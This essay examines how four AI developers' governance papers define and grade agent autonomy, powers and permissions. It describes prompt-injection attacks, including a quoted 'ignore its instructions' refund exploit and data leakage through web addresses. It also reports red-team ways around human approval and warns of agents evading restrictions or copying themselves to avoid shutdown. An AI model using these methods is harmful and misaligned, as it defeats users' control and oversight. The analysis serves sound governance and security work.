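# Dimensions of agency in AI developers' governance papers

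## What it means to grade agency, and what a usable definition needs

An AI agent is an AI model that plans steps and uses tools to pursue a goal, deciding its next action from what it observes. A chatbot returns text, but an agent can also run code, file documents, send messages or spend money, often with nobody watching each step. Since 2023, four companies that build such systems (OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic) have published documents on how to govern or secure them, and each has divided agency into parts, such as an agent's autonomy, its memory or the reach of its actions. Using those parts as dimensions, whether to call one agent more autonomous than another or to write a law that applies above a certain value, requires much more than naming them.

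### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent that files travel expenses. A user gives it photographs of receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. The system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. A fixed script would stop there, but the agent works in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. It can therefore recognize that it lacks the cap amount and ask the user whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

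Anthropic lists four components of such an agent, and any grade has to apply to one of them or to the combination. The model is the trained system that reads the receipts and makes the plan. The harness is the software and instructions around the model that turn its output into actions and set its limits; here it might include an instruction never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. Tools are the outside services the agent can use, such as email or the expense software, and without them the model could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. The same agent can reach different data on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone, and the stakes differ too.

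The borders are less firm than the list suggests. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), which came out a week earlier, counts the tools as part of the harness. Anyone grading "the harness" therefore has to say which definition they are using.

A tool call is an agent's single use of an outside function, such as sending an email or running code. A permission is a setting that allows an action, blocks it or makes it wait for human approval. For example, a user might always let the agent read a calendar but require approval for each invitation it sends. Human in the loop means that a person must approve or supply something before the agent continues. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent processes, such as an email containing a line that tells the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. In a March submission to the US government's Center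 for AI Standards and Innovation, Anthropic (2026) wrote that an agent has no reliable way to tell such instructions from legitimate content.

### Four documents with different purposes

There is no settled definition of an agent. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares four companies' definitions on seven features, including memory, planning and learning. Autonomy was the only feature the companies consistently required, and they disagreed about what qualifies. OpenAI and IBM exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey seems to include them. The academic survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) is organized around environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behavior and temporal coherence (roughly, staying consistent over time), which overlaps only partly with the features any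 of the four companies chose.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by OpenAI in 2023, is the earliest of the four documents and the only one built on a definition with degrees. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues wanted developers, deployers and users to agree on baseline practices, so that after an accident it would be clear who had fallen short of them. To specify what the practices apply to, they defined agenticness as the degree to which a system adaptably achieves complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. They also warned that many questions about putting the practices into use had to be answered before the practices could be codified.

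Microsoft followed in April 2025 with *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a list of failure modes, or ways a system can go wrong. Bryan, Severi and colleagues compiled it for the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the intended readers are security professionals and machine learning engineers. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failure modes after a year of testing, and described the result as a tool for threat modeling (working out in advance how a system might fail or be attacked), "not a compliance checklist."

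*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, May 2025) is security guidance for people who build agent products. Its three principles cover human control, limited powers and observable behavior. Anthropic published five principles in August 2025 in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, and the April 2026 piece with the expense agent shows how the company applies them in its products.

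It would be unfair to fault the four companies for not providing a way to measure agency, since none of them set out to do so. Problems arise when someone else uses their vocabulary in a standard or a statute.

### A property, a capability or a control

A name like "autonomy" can stand for three quite different kinds of thing.

The name of a dimension can refer to a graded property, which every system has to some degree. Shavit and colleagues write that agenticness is a property, not a category, and that no clear line separates agents from the chatbots of their day. The name can also refer to a capability that a system either has or lacks. Bryan and colleagues list autonomy in a table of five capabilities, alongside memory and collaboration, and write that most agents will have "some or all" of them. Or it can refer, in effect, to a control that a person imposes from outside. Google, for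 example, advises requiring human confirmation before an agent deletes large amounts of data, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can by default read files freely but must ask before changing them.

If the user of the expense agent switches the permission for submitting claims from "needs approval" to "always allow," the model and tools stay the same, and the agent still has the same capabilities on Microsoft's list of five. But it can now submit claims without asking, so it would get a higher grade for how far it acts without human approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) draws the same distinction, treating autonomy as a design decision that can be considered separately from capability. If that is right, the capability benchmarks that evaluators mostly rely on cannot by themselves measure an agent's autonomy.

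The three also call for different checks. An assessor grades a property, tests for a capability, and checks whether a control exists and whether it works. The last check is easy to skip. Microsoft spent a year attacking deployed agents and found that its testers exploited ways around the human in the loop more consistently than any other failure. Sometimes they wore users down with approval requests, and sometimes they split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. An assessor who took "a human approves each action" as proof of low autonomy would have been wrong about those systems.

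### Five questions for any dimension

These are the questions to put to each dimension in the four documents:

1. What object does it describe?
2. Does it have levels or a unit, with a rule for assigning them?
3. Do independent raters agree on the value?
4. Can the person who must comply know the value beforehand?
5. Does a higher value go with more harm?

A measurement needs an object, a scale with a rule for applying it, and raters who agree. A law also needs an object, along with a value people can know beforehand and a link to harm. It can use a simpler scale, because a single threshold is enough if people agree on where it falls.

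A grade of agency depends on what is being graded. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, scored six AI products for self-directed behavior on levels from 0 to 5. ChatGPT averaged 1.57 while in use because it mostly waits for a prompt, although Presgraves considers the underlying model highly capable. The same model in another harness could score quite differently. CSIS would also include the organization around the system, meaning what the agent may start by itself, what needs approval and who answers for the result. Any of these will do for measurement, as long as everyone means the same one. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a related point when they separate debates about what a concept means from debates about how to measure it. They want evaluators of generative AI to borrow measurement theory from the social sciences. In law, who carries the duty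 also depends on what a rule covers. A rule about models falls on the company that trains them, a rule about harnesses mostly on whoever builds the product, and a rule about permissions may fall on the user.

The clearest example of a unit in AI regulation is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one NVIDIA A100 chip running for a week at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for that week. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Nothing in the four companies' documents has a comparable unit.

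Agency is usually graded in levels, which form an ordinal scale: they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Presgraves defines each level by a yes-or-no test, which is a clearer rule than most vocabularies of agency have. But the ChatGPT figure of 1.57 is an average over seven dimensions, and averaging treats every step as the same size. A system that rose from level 3 to level 4 on one dimension and fell from 1 to 0 on another would keep the same average. The levels give no basis for deciding whether gaining the ability to set its own sub-goals cancels out losing the ability to respond at all.

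**The raters.** Agreement statistics correct for luck. The simplest, Cohen's kappa for two raters, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the raters agreed and $p_e$ how often they would have agreed by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, supplies a worked case. Three annotators gave each of 156 scenarios one of four labels: act, ask, request or refuse. Two of them agreed on whether the agent should act in 78.2% of scenarios. One had chosen "act" 73 times and the other 61 times, and at those rates chance alone would produce agreement in 50.7%. So kappa is (0.782 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or about 0.56. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that can take in all three annotators, came to 0.54 for acting or not acting and 0.44 for the four labels.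 That is moderate at best, and worse the finer the distinction.

*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) reports much higher agreement, with an alpha of 0.93 among three raters who sorted software developers' written answers about AI autonomy onto a five-level scale. I don't think the two results conflict, because sorting stated preferences into levels is easier than judging what an agent ought to do. Neither study had raters grade a running agent. Presgraves, who developed the highest-scoring agent, did grade agents but was the only rater, so agreement on that scale is unknown.

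Courts care about something close to rater agreement. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) quotes the US Supreme Court's 1926 test, under which a statute is unconstitutionally vague if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning and "differ as to its application." A law can pass this test even if raters disagree about whether a system is at level 2 or level 3, as long as the law's threshold lies elsewhere on the scale.

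**Knowing beforehand.** Under EU law's version of the vagueness rule, people must be able to work out exactly what their obligations are and act accordingly. Schuett adds that applying a definition should take little effort and only the information typically available. Training compute meets these requirements well because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Presgraves's scores drew on about eleven months of interaction with one system, which is fine for research but doesn't help a company that needs to know on launch day whether a rule covers its product. Agents are especially hard to classify before release because users change their permissions afterward. A definition also can't fix in advance the circumstances that often determine whether an agent has failed. In its March submission, Anthropic asked the US standards agency NIST to develop terms for the ways agents fail,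 but acknowledged in the same passage that whether a given behavior counts as a failure often depends on the deployment, what the user meant and what happened next.

**Harm.** Díaz and colleagues state that an agent's autonomy and power "correlate directly with increased risk." This seems right as a rule of thumb for security engineers, but lawmakers need a definition that neither catches harmless systems (over-inclusive) nor misses dangerous ones (under-inclusive). Schuett's examples show how easily a definition based on one dimension of agency can do both. A game-playing program can be very good at achieving goals and need no regulation. A self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians is bad at achieving its goals, so a definition based on successful goal-seeking would miss it.

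Heim and Koessler acknowledge that even training compute is only a crude proxy for harm, and that it weakens as training methods become more efficient. They recommend it as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, because better proxies, such as tests of what a model can do, are much harder to measure. The same trade-off is likely to arise with agents. Counting the tools an agent can call is easy, but one tool that transfers money probably matters more than ten that read calendars.

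## OpenAI's four components of agenticness (2023)

Shavit and colleagues (2023) treat agenticness as a matter of degree. They define a system as more agentic if it can achieve harder goals in more complex environments, adapt better, and work with less direct supervision. The popular picture of an AI agent at the time was a fictional helper like Samantha in the film *Her*, who can do more or less whatever her user asks. GPT-4 was less agentic, since it could answer hard questions but complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Shavit and colleagues divide agenticness into four components and give a question and an example for each.

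### The four questions

Goal complexity covers how hard the system's goal would be for a human to achieve and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. The goal can include targets for reliability, speed and safety. In the paper's example, a system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has greater goal complexity than a text classifier that can only sort the same questions into "programming" and "law." Both systems only return text, so a system can rank high on goal complexity without acting on the outside world.

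Goal complexity covers both how hard a system's goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. Difficulty for humans is an odd measure to apply to software. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for most people and trivial for a calculator, while clearing a dinner table is easy for people and hard for robots. The comparison makes more sense if the aim is to estimate how much human work a system could take over. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests comparing the length of the tasks an agent completes with the time humans need for similar ones. Difficulty also describes a particular goal, while range describes the system. If a user asks a powerful assistant to rename a file, the goal is easy, but the range of goals the assistant could achieve is unchanged.

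Environmental complexity is the complexity of the settings in which a system can achieve its goal. Shavit and colleagues give four signs of a complex setting: it crosses domains, involves several stakeholders, requires working over long periods or calls for multiple outside tools. They rank a system that plays any board game expertly above one that plays only chess, because it can succeed in a far greater range of environments. The example mostly illustrates range, since board games show few of the four signs: they need no outside tools and end within hours.

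Adaptability is how well a system reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances. Automated customer service that follows fixed rules ranks below human representatives, who can handle requests nobody foresaw. Grading an actual agent on adaptability would be difficult because the assessor has to present it with something novel. For a language model, that requires knowing roughly what was in the training data, which a company that only deploys the model usually doesn't know. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" notes, in its discussion of testing, that the real world contains a long tail of events that are hard to anticipate.

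Readers have also understood adaptability in different ways. Shavit and colleagues say that adding web browsing helps a language model with adaptability. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), which calls the OpenAI definition useful, also counts developers' ability to retrain a language model on new data and human feedback. Browsing lets a system find new information without changing the system, whereas retraining changes it. Two raters using these different readings could grade the same agent differently without either making a mistake.

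Independent execution is the extent to which a system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. The example is a car capable of level 3 autonomous driving on the car industry's scale, which ranks above a car that needs constant operation because it can operate without a human in certain circumstances. In a talk about the work, *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, Shavit (2024) explained that the driver of such a car doesn't have to hold the wheel or press the pedal in those circumstances.

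In all four examples, one side can do everything the other can and something more. The question-answering system could presumably sort questions as well, the general player also plays chess, human staff can follow the rules that the automated service follows, and a person can still drive the level 3 car by hand. Ranking pairs like these requires no scale at all. If $S_A$ is the set of situations in which system A succeeds and $S_B$ the set for system B, then A ranks above B whenever

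$$S_B \subset S_A$$

In most pairs of systems that a buyer or regulator would want to compare, neither can do everything the other can. A coding agent and a travel-booking agent each succeed at things the other can't do, and the examples don't help rank them.

### Why there is no line, and who has drawn one since

The paper does not separate agents from other systems because developers build agents by adding pieces to a language model one at a time. Chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, helps it plan. Running code helps with independent execution, and browsing helps with adaptability. Each addition moves the system along one or more dimensions, and it would be hard to say which one turned a chatbot into an agent. The researchers also expected progress on every dimension to continue. In his talk, Shavit considered whether GPT-4 is an agent and answered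 that there is "no binary notion," only "kind of a continuum."

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" uses the term "agentic AI systems" for the systems its practices cover, those with high degrees of agenticness, but doesn't specify how high.

Later papers have tended to restore a line between agentic and non-agentic systems, and they have used the names of the components more widely than the questions that went with them. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025), four characteristics determine the degree of agenticness, but ChatGPT alone does not count as agentic. *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (2025) reproduces the components and the idea of a gradual spectrum, then adds that AI agents become agentic AI systems when their capabilities reach "a sufficiently high threshold," but gives no value for it. The review table in *Towards Agentic AI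 Governance* (2026) lists sixteen works under "goal complexity," but describes it as something agentic systems are engineered for and does not suggest that one system might have more of it than another.

The most developed answer comes from Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. Bent accepts that agenticness is a spectrum but sets three minimum requirements for an agent. It must change its environment in a lasting way that an observer could detect, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep some representation of the state of its environment between interactions. Basic chatbots fail the first test, and only systems that pass all three go on to a graded assessment. Lawmakers could use these tests, although the first depends on whether a change is "meaningful," which people could dispute as much as they dispute what is agentic.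 Bent reports that the matter is pressing because a nonprofit advocacy group borrowed OpenAI's definition under the name "agenticity," and people working in public policy have already cited the result.

### What the definition leaves out

Shavit and colleagues separate agenticness from several properties that people might confuse with it. A highly agentic system need not be conscious, have interests that matter morally (moral patienthood), have motives of its own or resemble a person. It need not have a body either. Many purely digital systems are more agentic than most robots, though physical consequences can raise the stakes, as with a driverless car. They also call agenticness conceptually distinct from a system's performance on a given task and from the generality of its capabilities, though improvements in either may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent.

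Those last two exclusions are hard to reconcile with the components. Goal complexity concerns the range of goals a system could achieve, and the board-game example ranks systems by the range of environments they can handle. Most people would call this kind of range generality. Even if a range of goals differs from a range of capabilities, an assessor can only find out which goals a system can achieve by finding out what it is capable of.

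Performance raises a similar problem because it is built into the descriptions of the components. The system in the first example answers questions "correctly," the one in the second plays "expertly," and independent execution requires that a system "reliably" achieve its goals. It is unclear what would remain to be graded without performance.

The word "reliably" in the definition of independent execution matters most for governance. If two customer-service agents can issue refunds without approval, and one makes the right decision 99% of the time and the other 60%, the first has greater independent execution, but the second probably does more damage. An agent that acts without supervision and often fails scores low on this component, even if its failures cause serious harm.

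An example from Shavit's talk fits the pattern. Someone gave a language-model agent the goal of optimizing its own code. It created a new agent for the job and gave it the same instructions, and the new agent did the same, so each agent passed the job on and no work got done. Shavit took this as a sign that the systems of the time were not particularly good at being agentic. That is right by the definition, but nobody was supervising each step, and the low score would not have made the system safe if every new agent had been able to spend money. Later in the talk, he said the problems with these systems grow in proportion to how agentic they are. That is plausible for problems that come from competence, such as an agent finding its way around a restriction, but it doesn't hold for blunders.

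The paper gives good reasons to doubt that only reliable agents will be given enough authority to be dangerous. Shavit and colleagues describe adoption races, in which companies feel pressure to deploy agents that succeed on average but are unreliable in rare and important cases. In their opening example of harm, an agent asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan by mistake.

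A simpler fix is to separate acting without supervision from succeeding without it. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* in effect does this by listing "autonomy" where the OpenAI paper has "independent execution." This changes the definition by dropping the requirement of success, and the new definition probably tracks danger better.

Even if reliability counts toward independent execution, the component doesn't have a single value. For example, agent A might complete 90% of its tasks if a person approves one step and 40% if nobody does, while agent B completes 70% either way. Which has more independent execution depends on how much supervision counts as "limited," which the definition doesn't specify. A full description would give the success rate at each level of supervision.

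### Tools, totals and undefined words

The components also overlap. Multiple outside tools are a sign of environmental complexity, but a browsing tool also helps with adaptability, and a tool for running code helps with independent execution. An assessor who added up the four scores would count some tools more than once.

Shavit and colleagues also give no rule for combining the four components. They mention in a footnote that developers give language models tools to increase their "scores" on the dimensions, but they describe no way of scoring. Suppose an assessor scored each component from 0 to 5, giving a chess program 5 for goal complexity, 1 for environmental complexity, 1 for adaptability and 5 for independent execution, and an office assistant 3 on everything. Both sets of scores add up to 12, but multiplied together they come to 25 for the chess program and 81 for the assistant. The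 definition reads more like the product, because it describes complex goals *in* complex environments *with* limited supervision, and a system that lacks one of these seems not to fit. Shavit explained in the talk that a system becomes more agentic as any component increases, but this is true of both methods, so it doesn't settle which to use.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes the more basic objection that definitions of agents have long relied on undefined words such as "action" and "goal", and that newer definitions, including OpenAI's, have done little to help. This is probably less of a problem for a company deciding which precautions to take than for a court, which might have to decide whether a system that drafts an email and leaves it in a folder has taken an action.

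### What the researchers could reply

Shavit and colleagues could reply that they offered building blocks, and that they hoped to start a discussion of accountability without anchoring it too strongly in any direction. In a footnote to the list of components, they acknowledge that people define agency in many ways, and judge that many or all of their practices apply under many of those definitions. After each practice, they list questions they want settled before the practices are codified, more than thirty in all.

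The reply does little to help anyone who borrows the definition for a standard. The open questions are about the practices: how a deployer should judge an agent's reliability for a particular use, how to keep human approval from becoming a formality, and who is responsible when an agent can't be stopped. None is about how to assign a degree of agenticness or grade any of the four components. Answering them all might make the practices ready for a regulation, but it would leave the definition unchanged.

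### How far the seven practices depend on the definition

The practices are to test an agent for its task before relying on it, limit its actions and require approval for some of them, give it cautious default behavior, make its reasoning and actions visible, monitor it automatically, make it traceable to a responsible person, and make sure someone can shut it down. Shavit said in his talk that the group arrived at them by imagining an agentic system going wrong and asking what people could reasonably have done to prevent it. This method does not involve grading how agentic a system is.

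Testing for the task shows this well. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent may have to take a long sequence of correct actions, so that rare errors compound until failure becomes likely. Suppose the expense agent from the previous section has to take 100 actions to process a month of claims and gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, its chance of a clean run is

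$$P = p^n = 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single action is correct and $n$ is the number of actions. An agent that is wrong once in a hundred actions therefore fails on almost two batches out of three, and its chances are already slightly worse than even after 69 actions. For a 95% chance of a clean run it would have to make only about one error in 1,950 actions.

The chance of a successful run depends on the assumptions. If the agent notices and corrects four out of five of its mistakes, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.2% per action, and the chance of success rises to $0.998^{100}$, or about 82%. Errors in real systems also tend to cluster, because an agent that has misread one receipt may misread all the similar ones. At the same average error rate, clustering means that more runs have no errors, but the runs with errors have more of them.

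A deployer can estimate $p$ and $n$ by testing the agent on its own tasks, without judging how agentic it is. But the two numbers correspond to parts of the definition. Long sequences of actions are part of what makes an environment complex, and independent execution concerns the chance of success without help. Correcting one's own mistakes is a form of adaptability. The calculation shows how closely the components are linked. When the same agent moves from a 10-action task to a 100-action task, its success rate without supervision drops from 90% to 37%, so any grade for independent execution would have to state the length of the task.

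One early deployer, which was building an agent on GPT-4 to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud services, tested information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. Shavit and colleagues recommend such tests, particularly for high-risk actions such as financial transactions, but warn that success on each subtask doesn't show that the agent will chain them together reliably. They see few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use.

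Limits on actions depend even less on the definition of agenticness. The researchers advise requiring a person's approval for decisions too important to get wrong, such as an irreversible large financial transaction, and blocking some actions outright, such as controlling weapons. They also suggest that agents "time out" periodically until a person reviews and reauthorizes them. The stakes of the action or the passage of time trigger these controls, so a barely agentic script that could make an irreversible transfer would need the same approval as a sophisticated assistant. Much the same is true of traceability. The researchers would let agents remain anonymous in many circumstances but expect identification in dealings that involve private data or money.

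Shavit and colleagues expect fixed restrictions to become less effective as systems become more agentic. For example, an agent that is barred from an action but allowed to send email could persuade a person to take it. They also see a risk that people will lose the ability to shut down highly agentic systems, because stopping them would cost too much or because a system has copied itself elsewhere. A rough sense of more and less agentic is enough to understand these warnings, but to act on them, a deployer would have to know when a system had become agentic enough that blocking a tool was no longer sufficient protection. The paper doesn't identify that point. A grade built from the four components might not identify it either, since finding a way around a restriction seems to be a rather specific skill that testers could look for directly.

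The footnote's claim that the practices hold under many definitions seems right. But the practices would look nearly the same without this particular definition, so they can't be used to judge whether it is a good one.

### What OpenAI has graded since

In April 2025 OpenAI published *A practical guide to building agents* for product and engineering teams. The guide tells developers to rate each tool available to an agent as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether it can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. The rating then triggers safeguards, such as pausing for an automated check before a high-risk function runs or handing over to a person.

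This procedure is clearer than anything in the 2023 definition. Before launch, a developer can rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, and the rating has a consequence. In the guide's customer-service example, a tool that starts a refund is fairly clearly riskier than one that tracks an order. The middle of the scale is less clear, because the guide doesn't explain what separates low from medium or how to weigh the factors against each other. Sending an email, for example, costs nothing but can't be undone, so one developer could reasonably rate it low and another high. Since developers rate their own tools, the inconsistency might go unnoticed.

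The 2025 guide also separates agents from non-agents, which the 2023 paper declined to do. It states that simple chatbots, sentiment classifiers and other applications that don't use a language model to control a workflow "are not agents." This excludes programs similar to the text classifier that the 2023 paper placed at the low end of its spectrum. The guide has a different purpose, since its readers are deciding what to build, but OpenAI has still published two definitions of an agent.

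For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the grading applies to individual actions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, users can have a second AI agent review requests that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorization from the user and must not match any rule that forbids them. The policy denies critical-risk actions. Users control Codex's "level of autonomy" through two settings, which determine what it can technically do and when it must ask for approval. Autonomy here is something the user sets, whereas OpenAI's 2023 account treated independent execution as a property of the system.

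The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, required an assistant to act only within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. The scope covered which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggested recording it in fields such as allowed tools, latest time and maximum cost. Every scope had to include a shutdown timer, similar to the time-outs that Shavit and colleagues proposed in 2023. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant first confirms a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. OpenAI has since reorganized the document around five core values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026.

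Unlike the four components, a scope uses real units, dollars and hours, and both sides know the values before the work begins. But a scope applies to only one task, and it describes what the assistant may do, not how well it will do it. Two assistants could accept the same London scope, with its $4,000 limit, and differ greatly in how likely they are to book a hotel in the wrong city.

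## Google's limits on an agent's powers (2025)

In Google's security guidance of May 2025, Díaz and colleagues use "powers" to mean the actions an agent can take and the resources it can access. They want developers to restrict those powers to fit the agent's purpose and the amount of risk its user will accept. These limits apply to everything the agent can do, whereas OpenAI's scope of autonomy limits what an assistant may do on a single task.

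### Why autonomy and power raise the risk

Díaz and colleagues worry mainly about two outcomes. The first is a rogue action, which is unintended, harmful or against policy. For example, an agent told to "email Mike about the project update" might pick the wrong Mike and send him confidential information. The second is the disclosure of sensitive data, which attackers often cause through prompt injection.

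Díaz and colleagues argue that the autonomy and power that make agents useful also make them riskier. Each pass through an agent's planning loop is another chance for it to reason badly or take in an attacker's instructions. Power affects how much damage follows, because an agent that has no way to delete files can't delete them even if someone has completely fooled it. Autonomy without much power therefore adds little risk. A research agent that works unsupervised for hours but can only read public web pages is probably safer than a short script that can move money.

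*Focus on Agents*, a later addition to Google's security guidance, defines "autonomy" more narrowly, by the complexity of an agent's plans. The agent might choose a ready-made workflow or, at the more autonomous end, put together many steps as it goes. Letting the expense agent submit claims without asking would raise its autonomy in the usual sense but not in Google's, since its plans would be no more complex. The guidance also describes the severity of a rogue action as "directly proportional" to the agent's capabilities, but Google gives no unit for either.

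### Three duties for the deployer

Google sets three principles for agents. First, every agent must have well-defined human controllers. The system must distinguish their instructions from everything else it reads and ask for confirmation before critical or irreversible actions. An agent that serves a team also needs its own identity, so that one member can't accidentally trigger actions that affect another. Second, the agent's powers must be limited. Third, its actions, and where feasible its planning, must be observable, which requires secure logs of what it received, which tools it called and what it produced.

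A deployer could do all this for a simple script or a very capable assistant, and doing it wouldn't show which is more agentic. *Focus on Agents* assigns the controls for all three principles to "Model Consumers," the organizations that use a model in their own products.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks security practitioners whether their agent has its own identity with narrow credentials, keeps a clear record of its actions, and lets people oversee actions that involve critical systems or sensitive data. It also asks about the model's built-in defenses, guardrails in the tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing against prompt injection. The resulting report sorts these seven controls into those in place and those that need consideration. None of the questions asks what the agent can do, so a calendar assistant and an agent that makes bank transfers would get the same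 report for the same answers. Google offers the assessment as a way to start conversations.

Deployers can't fully meet the first principle with current models. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected that the guidance's questions about separating trusted instructions from other text imply a solution that doesn't exist. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge in the guidance that current language models don't rigorously separate the parts of a prompt. If a regulator copied the principle into law, no deployer of an agent built on these models could reliably comply.

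### Least privilege for each request

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program or user only the permissions its job requires. Usually an administrator works out the minimum once and leaves it alone. This suits a payroll program that does the same thing every month, but a general-purpose assistant might write a story in the morning and tidy a folder in the afternoon. If $T$ is the set of tasks the assistant handles and $N(t)$ is the set of permissions that task $t$ needs, the smallest fixed set that covers all its work is

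$$P_{\text{fixed}} = \bigcup_{t \in T} N(t)$$

The assistant therefore keeps the power to delete files while it writes the story. Díaz and colleagues want only the permissions relevant to each request to be active, which here means $N(t)$ alone, and they give the same example of blocking file deletion during creative writing. This matters more when an agent's tasks are more varied. They consider the distinction crucial because agents work in potentially unbounded environments and make reasoning errors. Chuvakin (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter from Google Cloud's security office, describes the principle as an emphasis on least privilege. That is fair, since it applies the old principle of least privilege to each request.

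Díaz and colleagues also require that maximum permission levels be "definable and enforceable," and that an agent be unable to raise its own privileges beyond what someone has authorized. *Focus on Agents* describes least privilege as the "upper bound" on an agent's permissions, so a deployer sets a limit in advance and the permissions in use vary beneath it with each request.

The ceiling is the closest the guidance comes to a measurable dimension. It concerns the list of permissions in the harness, which the deployer knows before launch, and two people who read the list should agree on what it contains. This makes it much easier to assess than adaptability. But the word "levels" implies a fuller ranking than the guidance provides. As with OpenAI's examples, the lists rank two agents only if one has every permission the other has, and Díaz and colleagues give no weights for comparing other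 pairs.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, already has enforceable limits on what it can do. According to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, an administrator's rules override the user's, and if a rule denies a tool outright, the model isn't offered that tool. By default, the agent can generally read files without asking but needs approval to write them. A user can switch to a "yolo" mode that approves every tool, but the administrator's rules still take priority.

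Some deployers will set these limits less carefully. In *Beyond Zero*, a paper from Google's parent company Alphabet, Valente and Zalewski (2026) warn that an agent may receive all the permissions of its human user, who often has more than necessary. A list of permissions can also understate what an agent can do. Díaz and colleagues explain that an attacker can extract private data through the seemingly harmless, read-only action of fetching a web page, by tricking the agent into putting the data in the page's address. An agent that can read private files and visit any website can therefore publish those files, even if publishing is not on its list. Comparing the limits on two agents would therefore require considering combinations of permissions as well as each one separately.

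### The policy engine and its dollar limits

Díaz and colleagues propose enforcing limits with a policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model. When an agent decides to use a tool, the engine intercepts the request and checks it against rules about the action's risk, the current context and possibly the agent's earlier actions. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

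Because the engine is outside the model, a persuasive message can't change its rules. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) describe a refund agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its instructions and pay $10,000 on a $149 order. They explain that writing "Never refund more than the order total" into the model's standing instructions doesn't solve the problem, because such instructions are only "soft constraints."

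A hard constraint can be perfectly predictable and still enforce the wrong limit. Saboo and Dong's demonstration rejects any command to update an order unless the command contains the text "149.00". This stops the $10,000 refund in their test. It would also stop a legitimate partial refund, which their agent is supposed to calculate, and it would allow the $10,000 refund if the command mentioned 149.00 anywhere else. These flaws are to be expected, since the code only illustrates the method with a single order.

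Díaz and colleagues give a clearer rule as their own example. The engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. Dollars are a real unit, and two raters would hardly ever disagree about whether a price is above $500. What the example lacks is a period or a total. As worded, the limit applies to each purchase, so an agent could buy seven $90 gift cards, spending $630, without the user hearing about it. If the threshold for confirmation is $c$ and the agent makes $n$ purchases a day, its unsupervised spending can approach

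$$E = c \times n$$

Fifty purchases a day at just under $100 each come to almost $5,000. To keep unsupervised spending under $500 a day, the deployer would have to cap the agent at five such purchases or have the engine keep a running total. The engine could probably keep a total, since Díaz and colleagues let it consider the chain of previous actions, but their example doesn't include one. A daily total would raise questions such as whether two agents working for the same user share one limit, and whether a $90 monthly subscription counts as $90 or as $1,080, its cost for a year.

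Google's products do not use a single unit for limits either. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a 2026 product that checks agents' tool calls, and one of its sample rules accepts refund requests only up to $80. A separate system sets rate limits, which control how often calls can happen, so anyone who wants to know the most an agent could refund in a day has to look up both settings and multiply. In its advice on writing rules, Google Cloud recommends a limit on account credits of "$50 per interaction" but does not specify whether a customer who starts a new chat gets a second $50.

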